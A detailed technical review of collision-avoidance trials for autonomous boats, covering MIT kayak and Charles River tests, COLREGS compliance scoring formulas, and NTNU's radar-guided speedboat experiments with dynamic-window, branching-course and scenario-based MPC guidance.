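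In the head-on trial, waypoints put the kayaks on a collision course. One ran the waypoint and head-on behaviours. The other ran only the waypoint behaviour, so it made no attempt to avoid a collision. Rule 14 requires both vessels to turn, but here the first kayak had to avoid the collision alone. It turned to starboard once the other was in range and within 15 degrees of meeting it head-on. When the angle grew past 15 degrees, the head-on behaviour switched off and the kayak went back to its route.

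In the crossing trial, too, only one kayak took avoiding action. It slowed down, let the other pass, and then sped up again. It slowed because its waypoint behaviour penalised leaving the shortest path but not losing time. The COLREGS allow a vessel to give way by slowing, but the kayak's choice came from this route setting and not from the rules.

The team loaded each kayak with the behaviour for the rule under test and gave it the other kayak's identity in advance, so the trials did not show whether the software could pick the right rule. When several behaviours were running, switching one off based on angle could make a kayak reclassify the encounter halfway through its turn.

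The kayaks shared their positions by radio, so the trials did not test detection either. Benjamin and colleagues say they used the radio link for convenience, so they could concentrate on decisions. They also imagined that authorities might one day confine uncrewed craft to zones where every vessel carries AIS.

They presented one representative run of each encounter and did not report passing distances or the number of runs, so the trials show that the method can work on a real boat but not how often it does. They declined to call the system "COLREGS compliant" because they thought proving this might be as hard as proving that a person who passes a written test on the rules will never cause a collision.

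### Five boats on the Charles River

Benjamin and colleagues planned to send six craft across each other's paths at random and compare rule-based avoidance with plain avoidance and none. Woerner's thesis made a similar comparison with up to five small boats on the Charles River and in many simulations. The rule-based program ran for more than 29 hours on the water and the plain one for more than 85. The boats shared their positions, and the team kept the test area clear of sailing boats, kayaks and rowing crews.

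With the plain program, two boats meeting head-on often turned toward the same side, then both turned back, like people trying to pass each other in a corridor. Rules prevent this by making each boat's actions predictable to the other.

Woerner simulated both programs with 32 combinations of settings and counted a collision whenever two boats came within a set distance, even if they would not have touched. The rule-based program had fewer collisions with 21 of the combinations, and the median improvement was between six- and sevenfold. The boats travelled almost exactly the same distance with either program. The plain program had fewer collisions with the other 11 combinations, by an average factor of 2.7. Woerner reports this average as 0.91, which is impossible because all 11 factors are above 1. He divided their total by 32 instead of 11.

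Where the settings let boats act early, the rule-based program was safer with all 16 combinations, but where boats had to act late, it was safer with only 5 of 16. Woerner suggests that the duty to stand on may have kept some boats on course for too long.

When the simulations ran at about 30 times real speed, the share of encounters that ended in a collision tripled. The effect disappeared at five times real speed. Woerner believes that at the higher speed the program could not finish its calculations in time and was steering by old information. An overloaded computer on a real boat could cause the same fault.

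Woerner (2016), in *Multi-contact protocol-constrained collision avoidance for autonomous marine vehicles*, extended the water tests to ten complex scenarios and more than 6,150 encounters, some with human-driven boats. The encounters were not independent of each other, because each pair of boats was counted separately and five boats make ten pairs.

The COLREGS describe encounters between two vessels, so the software runs a separate rule behaviour for each vessel nearby and adds up the results. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) warns that boats using this method still occasionally get into situations where only the correct emergency manoeuvre can prevent a collision, even when each boat is following the rules.

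### What "compliant" leaves out

After the kayak trials, many researchers described their methods as "compliant" with the COLREGS, a term Benjamin and colleagues had avoided. In their 2018 article on scoring, Woerner and colleagues list seven works that claim compliance without saying how much of the COLREGS they cover or how well. One is Woerner's own 2014 thesis, which uses the term in its title. Another, a 2014 method by Kuwata and colleagues, ruled out every turn to port in a head-on encounter but did not appear to favour turns to starboard large enough for the other vessel to notice.

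They blame the vagueness of the rules, authors who do not say which rules they mean, and the assumption that the written text covers everything mariners must do, although courts and custom have added a good deal to it. They also think few designers have much experience of navigating at sea. Claims to follow Rule 16 are a good example. Authors often make them after testing only crossings between two motor vessels, but the rule covers every give-way vessel, including overtaking vessels and some sailing vessels.

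As a remedy, they propose dividing the COLREGS into categories, such as lights, sound signals and restricted visibility, and requiring a measured result in each. Their formulas cover Rules 13 to 17, for power-driven vessels in sight of one another. The formulas give each encounter two scores from 0 to 100%, one for safety and one for following the rules.

The safety score is based on the range at the closest point of approach. The evaluator chooses a preferred range, a minimum acceptable range, a near-miss range and a collision range, and the score falls from 100% at the preferred range to zero at the collision range. This is more informative than counting collisions because a boat that repeatedly misses others by a few metres scores lower than one that keeps well clear.

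The evaluator can also take account of pose, meaning how the two vessels are pointing at that moment. Crossing close ahead of a ship is more dangerous than passing equally close behind her. Pose consists of two angles: the bearing of the other vessel from own ship's bow, and the bearing of own ship from the other vessel's bow. For an angle φ, the score is

(1 − cos φ) / (1 − cos φ_c)

up to a cut-off φ_c, for which Woerner and colleagues use 80 degrees in an example, and 1 beyond it. The score is zero if a vessel is pointing straight at the other. The software multiplies the scores for the two angles.

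The rule score starts at 100%. A give-way vessel loses marks for acting late, crossing ahead, or making a turn or speed change too small to notice. By default, the software counts a 30-degree turn as large enough, which is the lower of the two figures that Woerner and colleagues draw from custom and case law. A stand-on vessel loses marks for any turn above 2 degrees, up to half the score at 30 degrees, unless it had a good reason, such as avoiding an imminent collision. The formulas do not define when a collision is imminent, so the evaluator has to decide.

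### Scoring one crossing

The scoring can be tested on the crossing from the earlier sections, in which own ship must give way to a vessel 5 nautical miles off its starboard bow. This example uses a preferred range of 2 miles, a minimum range of 1 mile and a near-miss range of half a mile, with safety scores of 100%, 60% and 20%. A late turn can reduce the rule score by at most half. The other settings are the published defaults.

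| Own ship's turn to starboard | Passing distance | Safety score (range only) | Rule score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35° at once | 1.9 miles | 96% | 100% |
| 35° after 15 minutes | 0.8 miles | 42% | 68% |
| 13° at once | 0.8 miles | 47% | 100% |
| 10° at once | 0.7 miles | 34% | 33% |

These rule scores cover the size and timing of the turn and the ban on crossing ahead. They don't cover the duty to keep well clear, which Woerner and colleagues assess by reusing the safety score.

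The deduction for turning late is proportional to the distance the vessels have closed since detection. They were 5 miles apart at detection and 1.8 miles apart when own ship turned, so the deduction is 50% × (5 − 1.8)/5, or 32%.

For the 10-degree turn, the penalty is 50% × (30 − 10)/30, or 33%. Own ship also kept its speed, which carries a penalty of 50%. The program multiplies the fractions left after each penalty, 0.67 × 0.5, to give a score of 33%.

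A 13-degree turn scores 100% and a 12-degree turn scores 35%, although the scores should differ only slightly and both turns are well short of the 30 degrees that mariners expect. The jump occurs because the published procedure cancels both penalties if either is below 30%, and with the default settings the penalty for a small turn drops below 30% once the turn exceeds 12 degrees. This looks like a mistake, because it means a later branch of the procedure can never run. The head-on procedure avoids the problem by applying the penalty for a small turn directly.

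Including pose changes the safety score too. When own ship turns 35 degrees at once, it has the other vessel 66 degrees off its port bow at the closest approach and is well behind the other's beam. With the 80-degree cut-off for both angles, the pose score is 71%. Woerner and colleagues offer several ways to combine it with the range score. The manoeuvre scores 96% for safety on range alone, 69% if the two scores are multiplied, and 100% if pose is used only as a bonus of up to 20%.

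### Who sets the numbers

Woerner and colleagues concede that the scores depend largely on the evaluator's settings. They consider this useful because an authority could adapt the settings to local waters, and they leave the pass mark to a body such as the US Coast Guard. During development, however, the software's designer is likely to choose the settings, and could choose ones that favor the software.

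The choice of settings can change which of two programs scores higher, even when both are scored with the same settings. In the table, the prompt 13-degree turn has a better rule score than the late 35-degree turn. If the level below which penalties are cancelled is 20% instead of 30%, the 13-degree turn drops from 100% to 36% and falls behind. This weakens a common defence of scores, that they are still good for comparing two programs if the settings stay the same. Heistand and Payne, in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, use scores this way to check whether each new version of a boat's software is better than the last.

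Heistand and Payne's own formula is a weighted average of ten measures, in which the minimum range counts three times and crossing ahead counts twice. A turn that is too small can lower the score by at most one-thirteenth of the total, whereas Woerner and colleagues' formula can take away half. A textbook turn at constant speed also loses a thirteenth, because one of the ten measures is the size of the change in speed. Heistand and Payne too leave open what score would show that a vessel is safe to operate.

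A score is still more useful than the word "compliant." A human examiner who passes a boat after watching it also has a minimum distance and a minimum turn in mind, but nobody else can inspect them. The scoring program needs only the vessels' recorded positions, so a critic can rescore the same encounter with other settings, as in the table. Others can check a score this way only if it is published with its settings and the recorded tracks.

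Woerner and colleagues want the scores to support a "road test" that autonomous vessels would have to pass before sailing among other traffic. An observer on shore would receive accurate positions from every vessel and score each encounter in real time. In their trials, coloured rings appeared on the observer's screen when boats came too close or a rule score fell below a set level. Because the observer's positions are more accurate than the boat's own, a sensor error that led to a bad manoeuvre would lower the score, but the observer could not identify the cause from the score alone. *Methods for Testing COLREGS Compliance in Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, another MIT thesis, develops test cases for the same purpose.

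Encounters between several vessels are a harder problem for the road test than the choice of settings. In *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov simulate three vessels heading for the same point from directions 120 degrees apart. Each must give way to the vessel on its starboard side and hold its course for the one on its port side. It cannot do both, so scoring each rule separately would penalise any manoeuvre.

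They instead measure how much a vessel reduces the risk to everyone and how early she acts. In this encounter, an ideal set of manoeuvres scored 0.99 and a planner that followed the COLREGS scored 0.78. Measuring this way removes the conflict between rules, but the scores still depend on settings. Stankiewicz and colleagues chose several constants by trial and arbitrarily set the distances at which a vessel should begin to act, according to the size of the vessels.

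*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) derives its measures from a version of the rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment or in a certain order. It grades a collision by the relative speed of the vessels. Tying each measure to a written rule gives a designer less freedom to invent a formula, but someone still has to choose the distance that counts as a collision.

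## A radar-guided speedboat in the Trondheimsfjord

In 2017 researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested how errors in radar tracks affect guidance. The two earlier trials had not shown this, because the MIT kayaks sent each other their positions by radio and the target vessel on the Lisbon lake existed only in software. The NTNU researchers used the Telemetron, an 8.45-metre speedboat owned by the company Maritime Robotics. In May the boat used radar to avoid another vessel, but its software kept changing the plan. By October the team had written a new guidance program, which they tried in seven encounters.

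The trials were part of the Autosea project. According to NTNU's project page, *Approach*, tracking and guidance are separate modules, whereas some researchers train a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Because the modules were separate, the team could compare the tracks with the target's true course to see how poor they were, and could replace the guidance without replacing the tracker.

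### The dynamic-window trial

*Radar-based Maritime Collision Avoidance using Dynamic Window* (Eriksen, Wilthil and colleagues, 2018) describes the tracker, which used a probabilistic data association filter. The Jetyak's software matched one echo to each track. This filter instead calculates the probability that each echo near the predicted position came from the target, then corrects the track using an average of the echoes weighted by those probabilities. A stray echo from a wave therefore does less harm, though it still pulls the track slightly to one side. To steady the course estimates, the team added a least-squares procedure that recalculated the target's recent motion from the filter's output.

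The guidance program used the dynamic window method, which roboticists developed for ground vehicles. The "window" is the set of speeds and turn rates the vehicle can reach in the next moment, given how quickly it can accelerate. The program projects the arc each combination would produce, rejects arcs that lead to a collision, and picks the best of the rest.

On the fjord, the estimates of the target's speed and course were noisy, and the dynamic window reacted to each new one. When the estimated course swung from too far left to too far right, the side that looked safer changed too. The software therefore repeatedly changed its planned manoeuvre, although the target's behaviour had not changed. A crew on another vessel could not have told what the boat was going to do.

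The method also assumes that the boat will keep the same turn rate for the whole prediction. A boat turning at 3 degrees per second changes course by 30 degrees in ten seconds, which is a sensible avoiding manoeuvre, but after a minute it is heading back the way it came. Crews normally turn onto a new course and then hold it, which the dynamic window cannot represent.

### How far a course error moves the target

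A slow vessel is particularly hard to track. The target in the October trial moved at 2.5 metres per second, and the radar updated every 2.5 seconds, so the target advanced about 6 metres, or half its length, between updates. If the tracker adds a false sideways speed of 0.9 metres per second, the estimated course is wrong by 20 degrees. The same error would shift the estimated course of a vessel moving at 10 metres per second by only 5 degrees.

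The guidance predicts the target's future positions by assuming that it will keep its estimated speed and course. A course error therefore moves the predicted position further from the true one the further ahead the program looks. If the speed V is right and the course is wrong by an angle ε, the distance between the two positions after a time t is

2Vt sin(ε/2)

For a target at 2.5 metres per second this gives:

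| Course error | After 55 seconds | After 80 seconds | After 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 35 m | 131 m |
| 20° | 48 m | 69 m | 260 m |
| 40° | 94 m | 137 m | 513 m |

In October the tracker's course estimates often fluctuated by more than 20 degrees, and in one run by up to 40. The new guidance looked only 55 seconds ahead, so a 20-degree error was a minor problem for a boat trying to stay 125 metres away. A program that used the same tracks to plan five minutes ahead could place the target on the wrong side of own ship. The course estimate would have to be accurate to within 10 degrees to keep the position error below 125 metres five minutes ahead.

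This limits what the speedboat trials can show about larger ships. The full-size version of the Lisbon tanker would take about a minute just to respond to its rudder, so a 55-second horizon would be too short to be useful. Large target vessels usually move faster than 2.5 metres per second, which makes their courses easier to estimate, but a large ship must also predict those courses much further ahead.

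A more accurate track of a target vessel helps at every prediction horizon. In *Autonomous Marine Collision Avoidance With Sensor Fusion of AIS and Radar*, Hem, Brekke and colleagues (2024) combined AIS and radar data on a 6-metre boat that met two target vessels, and the collision avoidance program used the combined tracks. *Maritime Target Tracking with Exteroceptive Sensors and Target-Provided Information*, an NTNU thesis, finds that using the position, speed and course sent by a target generally improves tracking, sometimes considerably. Neither approach improves the track of a boat without a transponder.

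### A tree of manoeuvres

Branching-course model predictive control (branching-course MPC) replaced the dynamic window. Eriksen and colleagues designed it to tolerate noisy tracks and to manoeuvre the way crews do. It compares plans of three successive manoeuvres. For the first manoeuvre, the program starts from the boat's present state and combines five possible changes of speed with five of course, which makes 25 options. For the second and third, it tries only three changes of course each. This produces 25 × 3 × 3 = 225 complete plans, minus any that contain a speed or turn the boat could not sustain. Trying all 25 combinations at every stage would produce 15,625.

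Every manoeuvre lasts 5 seconds. In a turn, the turn rate builds up for two seconds, stays constant for one and falls back to zero over the last two, so a turn that peaks at 10 degrees per second changes the course by 30 degrees. The boat then holds its new course until the next branching point. These points come 5 and 25 seconds after the start of the plan, which lasts 55 seconds. Long straight stretches let the program plan further ahead without adding branches, and make the turns easier for other crews to notice.

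A limited set of turns may not include the one that leads back to the planned route, so the program calculates that turn separately by aiming at a point on the route 500 metres ahead. It then replaces the most similar turn in the set with this one. For example, if the boat is 100 metres right of its route, this turn puts it on a course 11 degrees left of the route's direction.

The program gives each path a penalty score and picks the path with the lowest. The boat follows that path for only 5 seconds before the program builds a new tree. The calculation takes much less time than that. A 2018 version with the same number of branches took about 0.4 seconds. Most of the delay in reacting to another vessel came from the radar and the tracker.

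### Penalty regions around the target

The cost has three parts:

cost = 1 × (departure from the route) + 6,000 × (closeness to vessels) + 4,200 × (change of plan)

The departure term sums the boat's distance in metres from its intended position over every second of the plan, with an added penalty for heading in a different direction. The closeness term sums a penalty in the same way, based on where the boat would be relative to each target vessel.

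Three nested regions surround the target and move with it. The penalty is zero at the outer edge of the margin region, rises slowly to 0.1 at the edge of the safety region, then rises steeply to 1 at the edge of the collision region. Because the penalty changes gradually, a small error in the target's position changes a path's penalty only slightly, whereas a hard boundary could make the path acceptable at one update and forbidden at the next.

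The regions are lopsided. Measured from the target, their edges lie at these distances:

| Direction from the target | Collision region | Safety region | Margin region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 50 m | 150 m | 250 m |
| Starboard side | 125 m | 175 m | 225 m |
| Port side and astern | 25 m | 75 m | 125 m |

The program represents the COLREGs through this shape. In a head-on encounter, a boat that turns to starboard passes on the target's port side, where the regions are small, so this turn usually incurs a lower penalty. For a boat that must give way in a crossing, passing behind the target usually incurs a lower penalty than passing ahead of it. The program can still turn the boat the other way if the usual manoeuvre would incur a higher penalty, but it must then leave more room. Eriksen and colleagues wanted this freedom for a stand-on vessel that has to act under Rule 17, because the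 normal manoeuvre may no longer be safe by then.

The program does not classify encounters, so it cannot identify own ship as the stand-on vessel. Own ship holds its course only because the program predicts no more than 55 seconds ahead. If own ship is moving at 5 metres per second and the target is crossing at 2.5, a collision course starts to incur a penalty when the two are roughly half a kilometre apart. Until then, own ship stands on, whether or not the rules require it to. The middle layer, which was meant to handle giving way early, was not included in these trials.

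### The price of changing the plan

The last term of the cost function, which Eriksen and colleagues call the transitional cost, addresses the fault that the May trial exposed. The program compares the first manoeuvre of each path with the speed and course that the autopilot is following. The path closest to the current plan gets no penalty, and any path that starts differently gets a penalty of 4,200.

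A new plan must therefore be better by more than 4,200 to replace the current one. This equals the penalty for spending 7 seconds at the edge of a target's safety region, or 0.7 seconds at the edge of its collision region. It also equals the penalty for being 76 metres off the route for the full 55 seconds, ignoring the penalty for direction.

Suppose a noisy estimate makes a turn to port look better by 3,000. The boat keeps to its plan, and the next estimate will probably remove the apparent advantage. If the target has really turned, the advantage is likely to persist and grow as the vessels approach, until the program changes the plan. A thermostat similarly switches the heating back on only after a room has cooled by a degree or two. The drawback is that the boat reacts more slowly to small but real changes.

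The transitional cost is a yes-or-no condition. The design avoids these elsewhere because noise can flip them, but this one depends only on own ship's planned speed and course, so errors in the target's track cannot switch it on or off.

### Seven runs in October

On 12 October 2017 the Telemetron met the Ocean Space Drone 1, a 12-metre former lifeboat of about 10 tonnes. This target vessel held a steady course at 5 knots on autopilot and never gave way. The Telemetron's planned route was a straight line that would have led to a collision. Its computer recorded the target's AIS messages, which gave the team a much more accurate track to compare with the radar's.

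| Run | Encounter | Source of target's track | Followed Rules 13–15? | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Head-on | AIS | No | 197.8 m |
| 1.2 | Head-on | Radar | Yes | 100.8 m |
| 1.3 | Head-on | Radar | Yes | 132.5 m |
| 2.1 | Crossing, target from starboard | Radar | Yes, but passed ahead | 214.0 m |
| 2.2 | Crossing, target from starboard | Radar | Yes | 106.2 m |
| 3 | Overtaking | Radar | Yes | 127.3 m |
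| 4 | Crossing, target from port | Radar | Not applicable | 231.7 m |

The minimum distances mostly reflect the sizes of the regions. In the four runs where the boat passed on the target's port side or astern, the minimum distance was between 100 and 133 metres, and the margin region there extends to 125 metres. In the other three, it was between 197 and 232 metres, and the margin region extends to 225 or 250 metres. The run with the smallest distance was therefore not necessarily the most dangerous. A more useful result is that the boat never entered the safety region, even when course estimates were wrong by 20 or 40 degrees.

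The radar runs were also fairly smooth. In run 1.2, the predicted distance to the target varied considerably between updates, but the boat made a single clear turn to starboard. Run 1.3 had larger course errors and some wobbling, which Eriksen and colleagues attributed mostly to noise and thought a higher transitional cost might fix.

Eriksen's doctoral thesis, *Collision avoidance and motion control for autonomous surface vehicles* (2019), concludes that the new method suits the bottom layer of a collision avoidance system better than the dynamic window does. The October runs support this, but they are not a direct comparison because the two test programs ran five months apart. Seven runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

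### A turn to port with accurate data

The boat broke the head-on rule only in run 1.1, when it had the best information about the target. Eriksen and colleagues had used AIS in that run to check that the guidance worked before they added radar noise. The boat turned to port, which they attribute to its position slightly to port of the planned route and to the target's course, which was at a slight angle to the route.

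Suppose the two vessels approach each other along the same line. To stay out of the margin region, own ship must move 125 metres to starboard or 225 metres to port. If it is already d metres to port of the line, these distances become 125 + d and 225 − d, which are equal when d is 50. Any further to port, the port turn, which breaks Rule 14, is the shorter one. This calculation ignores the other parts of the cost, but it suggests that an offset of only about 50 metres is enough to cancel the preference for starboard. A 20-degree course error moves the target's predicted position by almost as much in 55 seconds, so in a radar run noise could determine which side the boat passes on.

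Eriksen and colleagues point out that the boat passed with extra clearance when it ignored the normal rule, and they cite Rule 17 to justify letting it do so. That justification is weak for a head-on encounter, where neither vessel has to stand on. The clearance in run 1.1 was large partly because the target held its course. If the target had turned to starboard under Rule 14, it would have moved towards the same side as the Telemetron, and the clearance would have shrunk when both crews expected it to grow. As with the MIT kayaks, the rule was only one of several preferences added together, so another could outweigh it.

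Run 2.1 has a similar weakness. The target approached from starboard, so the Telemetron had to give way. It turned to port and passed ahead of the target. Eriksen and colleagues count this as compliant because the COLREGs do not strictly forbid passing ahead. But Rule 15 requires the give-way vessel to avoid passing ahead if circumstances allow, and the researchers mention nothing that prevented the Telemetron from passing behind, as it did in run 2.2.

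In run 4 the target approached from port and failed to give way. The Telemetron turned to starboard, as Rule 17 recommends, and slowed to the lowest speed the program allowed. This happened to be the target's speed, so the two vessels travelled side by side. The Telemetron stayed just outside the 225-metre margin on the target's starboard side and could not get back to its route. It could have sped up and passed ahead, but the program did not find this option because the benefit lay beyond its 55-second planning horizon, which is short enough to limit the effect of radar noise.

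### A navigation mark, a ferry and a leisure craft

Some of the most informative events were unplanned. In run 3 the Telemetron overtook the target on its port side, as intended. About 130 seconds into the run, the radar detected a navigation mark ahead and to port. The tracker did not distinguish fixed objects from moving ones, so the guidance treated the mark as a vessel. As a result, the Telemetron turned back towards its route early, when it was only about 200 metres ahead of the target.

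A fixed mark needs only a small circle around it, but the regions around this one extended up to 250 metres. They would also have extended furthest in an arbitrary direction, because the estimated course of a stationary object is only noise. The short-term layer did not use charts, which show where navigation marks are. In a harbour approach with many marks, this fault could block much of the safe water.

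Two vessels that were not part of the experiment entered run 1.3. One was a fast leisure craft without AIS. The other was the high-speed passenger ferry *Trondheimfjord II*, which approached from behind after the Telemetron had avoided its planned target. The Telemetron turned to starboard again and let the ferry pass. Nobody intervened in either encounter.

These encounters are better evidence about detection than the planned ones, because the team had not arranged for the vessels to be there, but they are weaker evidence about following the rules. The ferry was overtaking, so it had to keep clear, and the Telemetron should have held its course until the ferry was plainly failing to keep clear. The ferry later turned towards Trondheim harbour. Its crew may have been about to give way or relying on the speedboat to move.

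The tracker was slow to register the ferry's turn because of the radar's update rate and the filter's lag. The radar then stopped detecting the ferry, which left a large error in the ferry's estimated course. A high transitional cost steadies the boat when the estimates are noisy, but it cannot help when the track is consistently wrong. *Autonomous COLREGs-Compliant Decision Making using Maritime Radar Tracking and Model Predictive Control* (Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues, 2019) addresses lost and false tracks with a different form of MPC.

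### Another trial, and a wish for simulation

Brekke, Wilthil and colleagues (2019) say in *The Autosea project* that lessons from successive trials made the project's methods more robust. In one such trial, on 27 September 2018, the same two boats met again in the fjord. Eriksen and Breivik (2019), in *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles*, describe how they had changed the program in the meantime.

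The researchers split the transitional cost in two, with 2,100 for a change of speed and 1,050 for a change of course. In the old version, a path that changed speed had already incurred the full 4,200 and could change course without adding to it. They also moved the first branching point from 5 to 20 seconds, which extended the horizon to 80 seconds. Each plan now began with one manoeuvre followed by 15 seconds on a steady course, though the program could still choose a new plan every 5 seconds. They added a penalty for fixed obstacles and tested it with simulated islands, while radar still tracked the moving target.

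The boat avoided collision in all four scenarios, one of which had no moving target. It passed 167.1 metres from the target in the head-on encounter, 76.1 metres in the crossing and 145.3 metres when overtaking. In the crossing, an obstacle to starboard kept the boat from turning early, and it passed only about a metre outside the 75-metre safety region behind the target. When overtaking, the boat passed to starboard because an obstacle blocked the port side, and it slightly entered the safety region.

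Eriksen and Breivik report less wobbling than with the original program, even though they had cut the penalty for changing course to a quarter of its former value, against earlier advice to raise it. The longer first step and the separate penalties may explain the improvement, but the scenarios were different, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. In the crossing, the boat returned to its route slowly because the transitional cost was now slightly too high for it to switch to a more direct path. It sometimes zigzagged beside the imaginary islands because none of the available paths ran exactly parallel to the shore. Algae had grown on the hull since the team tuned the autopilot, changing how the boat responded and making it overshoot its turns.

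Both articles end with a wish for an extensive simulation study, since the trials had raised questions that more days on the fjord could hardly answer. The program has around 20 settings, and changing one can affect several kinds of encounter. At sea, the wind, the traffic, the radar noise and even the state of the hull differ from run to run, so the team cannot tell whether a smoother path comes from a new setting or from better conditions. In a simulator, they could repeat the same encounter with the same errors and change one setting at a time. Eriksen and colleagues particularly wanted smoother paths, because other crews have to judge from the boat's movements what it will do next.

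Such a study needs realistic radar errors, because even the dynamic window might do well if the simulated tracks were too clean. The October trial supplied some of the data. The team had recorded the target's radar track alongside its AIS track, so they could measure how the errors varied over time. They also used simulation to test a layered system, which the speedboat had lacked. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) places branching-course MPC beneath a route planner and a middle layer that makes the vessel give way early under the COLREGs.

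## Choosing from a fixed set of manoeuvres: trials in Norway and the North Sea

Branching-course MPC, the program that Eriksen and colleagues tried on the Telemetron, planned no more than 80 seconds ahead. The short horizon limited the harm from radar noise, but the program could miss a good manoeuvre whose benefit came later. Another NTNU program, which used scenario-based MPC, steered the same speedboat with a horizon of 300 seconds. Johansen, Cristofaro and Perez (2016) tested this method only in simulation, in *Ship Collision Avoidance Using Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control*. Hagen (2017) implemented a version in an NTNU thesis, with help from Maritime Robotics for full-scale testing. Kufoalor and colleagues then connected the method to a radar tracker and tried it in the Trondheimsfjord against two target vessels at once.

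### Thirty-nine candidates

The program chooses from a fixed list of manoeuvres. It combines 13 changes of course, between 90 degrees to port and 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with three speeds (full, half and stop). This gives 39 candidates, one of which is to carry on as before. The 2016 version also included full reverse, which made 52.

For each candidate manoeuvre, the program simulates the boat's movement over the next 300 seconds and checks the result every 5 seconds. The simulation includes the boat's inertia, water resistance and the autopilot's control rules, so the predicted path allows for the time the boat needs to turn.

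Each candidate stays the same for the whole 300 seconds, so the program cannot plan to turn now and turn back in two minutes. The boat returns to its route only when "no change of course" scores best in a later update. Johansen and colleagues accept that a plan with a change halfway might be safer, but allowing just one change would raise the number of combinations from 52 to 52², or 2,704.

In exchange, the program always finds the best candidate on its list after a known number of simulations. Optimisers that improve a plan step by step can get stuck on one that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and their running time is hard to predict. The program also adds its chosen change of course to the course ordered by the existing guidance system, so a shipowner could fit it to an autopilot already on board.

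### What a candidate costs

The cost of candidate k is

H_k = max [ l × c + μ + τ ] + f + g

Here c is the penalty for a possible collision, and l is a discount for target vessels that the radar has lost. μ penalises a candidate that breaks the COLREGs, and τ penalises abandoning a manoeuvre that follows them. The last two terms, f for changing course or speed and g for running aground, are penalties that apply to the candidate as a whole. "Max" means the program takes the worst value over all target vessels and all moments in the 300 seconds. The program chooses the candidate with the lowest H_k.

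In the 2016 version, the collision cost at time t, when the vessels are a distance d apart, is

c = K × |**v**|² × (1/t) × (d_safe/d)⁴

if d is no larger than the safety distance d_safe, and zero otherwise. K is a weight, and **v** is the relative velocity. Its square makes the cost proportional to the energy of an impact, so when a collision is unavoidable the program prefers a slow one. In Trondheim the safety distance was 185 metres, a tenth of a nautical mile, plus half the target vessel's length.

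Suppose own ship is heading north at 5 metres per second. A 12-metre target vessel, 1,200 metres ahead and 60 metres to the right of own ship's line, is heading south at 2.5 metres per second. The program chooses among three manoeuvres, all at full speed: hold course, turn 30 degrees to starboard, or turn 30 degrees to port. K is 1, and the boat turns instantly. The penalties for breaking a rule (20), turning to starboard (3) and turning to port (5) are invented. There is no land nearby and no manoeuvre under way, so g and τ are zero.

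If own ship holds course, the vessels pass 60 metres apart after 160 seconds. The collision cost at that moment is 7.5² × (1/160) × (191/60)⁴, which is 36. The target vessel also passes on own ship's starboard side, which the program counts as breaking a rule.

| Candidate | Passing distance | Collision | Rules | Turning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 60 m | 36 | 20 | 0 | 56 |
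| 30° to starboard | 356 m | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 30° to port | 469 m | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The program chooses the starboard turn, although the port turn would leave over 100 metres more room, because room beyond the safety distance does not lower a manoeuvre's total. If a shoal blocked the starboard turn and the penalty for running aground were 100, its total would rise to 103 and own ship would turn to port.

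The factor 1/t gives avoiding a collision more weight relative to obeying a rule as the vessels approach each other. The same near miss carries a penalty of 19 if it is 300 seconds away, slightly less than the penalty for breaking a rule, and 193 if it is 30 seconds away. The boat is therefore more likely to break a rule when danger is close, which is roughly what Rules 2 and 17 allow. The factor also gives less weight to distant predictions, which are the least reliable.

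This calculation underestimates the risk of stopping, because a stopped boat would not meet the target vessel for 480 seconds and the simulation ends after 300. The collision penalty would therefore be zero, and only the penalty for slowing down prevents the system from selecting this option. Kufoalor and colleagues set the penalties to favour changes of course over changes of speed so that other crews could see clearly what the boat was doing.

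Taking the worst case has a drawback when there are several vessels. A candidate manoeuvre that endangers two vessels, at costs of 36 and 35, ranks ahead of one that endangers a single vessel at a cost of 37, although most navigators would choose the second.

The collision cost also causes trouble at the edge of the safety region, where it jumps from zero to a positive value. In simulations, Johansen and colleagues saw the commands switch rapidly back and forth when a target vessel was near the edge. They suggest more cautious settings and a smoother formula. Branching-course MPC avoids the jump by raising its penalty gradually.

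### Five minutes ahead with a noisy radar

Over a 300-second horizon, course errors like those in the 2017 trials would put a slow target vessel's predicted position off by more than the safety distance. Kufoalor and colleagues relied on several precautions to keep such errors from making the boat steer as unsteadily as it had with the dynamic window.

One change was in the tracker, which assumed typical radar errors of 20 metres in range and 2.3 degrees in bearing. At one nautical mile, 2.3 degrees is 74 metres sideways, so the region where the vessel might be is much wider than it is deep. Describing the errors in range and bearing before converting them to north and east made the speed and course estimates for distant vessels fluctuate less.

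Another Kalman filter, between the tracker and the guidance, smoothed the tracks further. The candidates are also so far apart that a small shift in a track seldom changes which one the guidance chooses. At 10 knots, two courses that differ by 15 degrees lead to points 400 metres apart after 300 seconds. When two candidates score almost the same, a small shift can still change the choice, and τ then makes the boat less likely to abandon a turn that follows the rules.

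The program also allows for changes in the target vessel's motion. Besides the estimated speed and course, it tests a slower and a faster speed, and a course to either side. The offsets are larger for slowing down and turning to starboard, because a vessel that follows the COLREGs is more likely to do either of these. Typical values are 1 metre per second slower and 0.1 faster, and 5 degrees to starboard and 1 to port. The program widens each offset by the recent scatter in the estimates, up to a limit.

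These offsets are small. An offset of five degrees moves the predicted position of a vessel travelling at 2.5 metres per second by 65 metres after 300 seconds, whereas an avoiding turn is usually 30 degrees or more. The program allows for a target vessel that drifts off its course, but it can react to a turn that large only after the radar has detected it.

### When the radar loses a vessel

The tracker is an extended version of the probabilistic filter used in the 2017 trials. For every track, it also calculates the probability that the vessel exists. It passes a new track to the guidance system once this probability exceeds 95%, and deletes the track if the probability falls below 10%.

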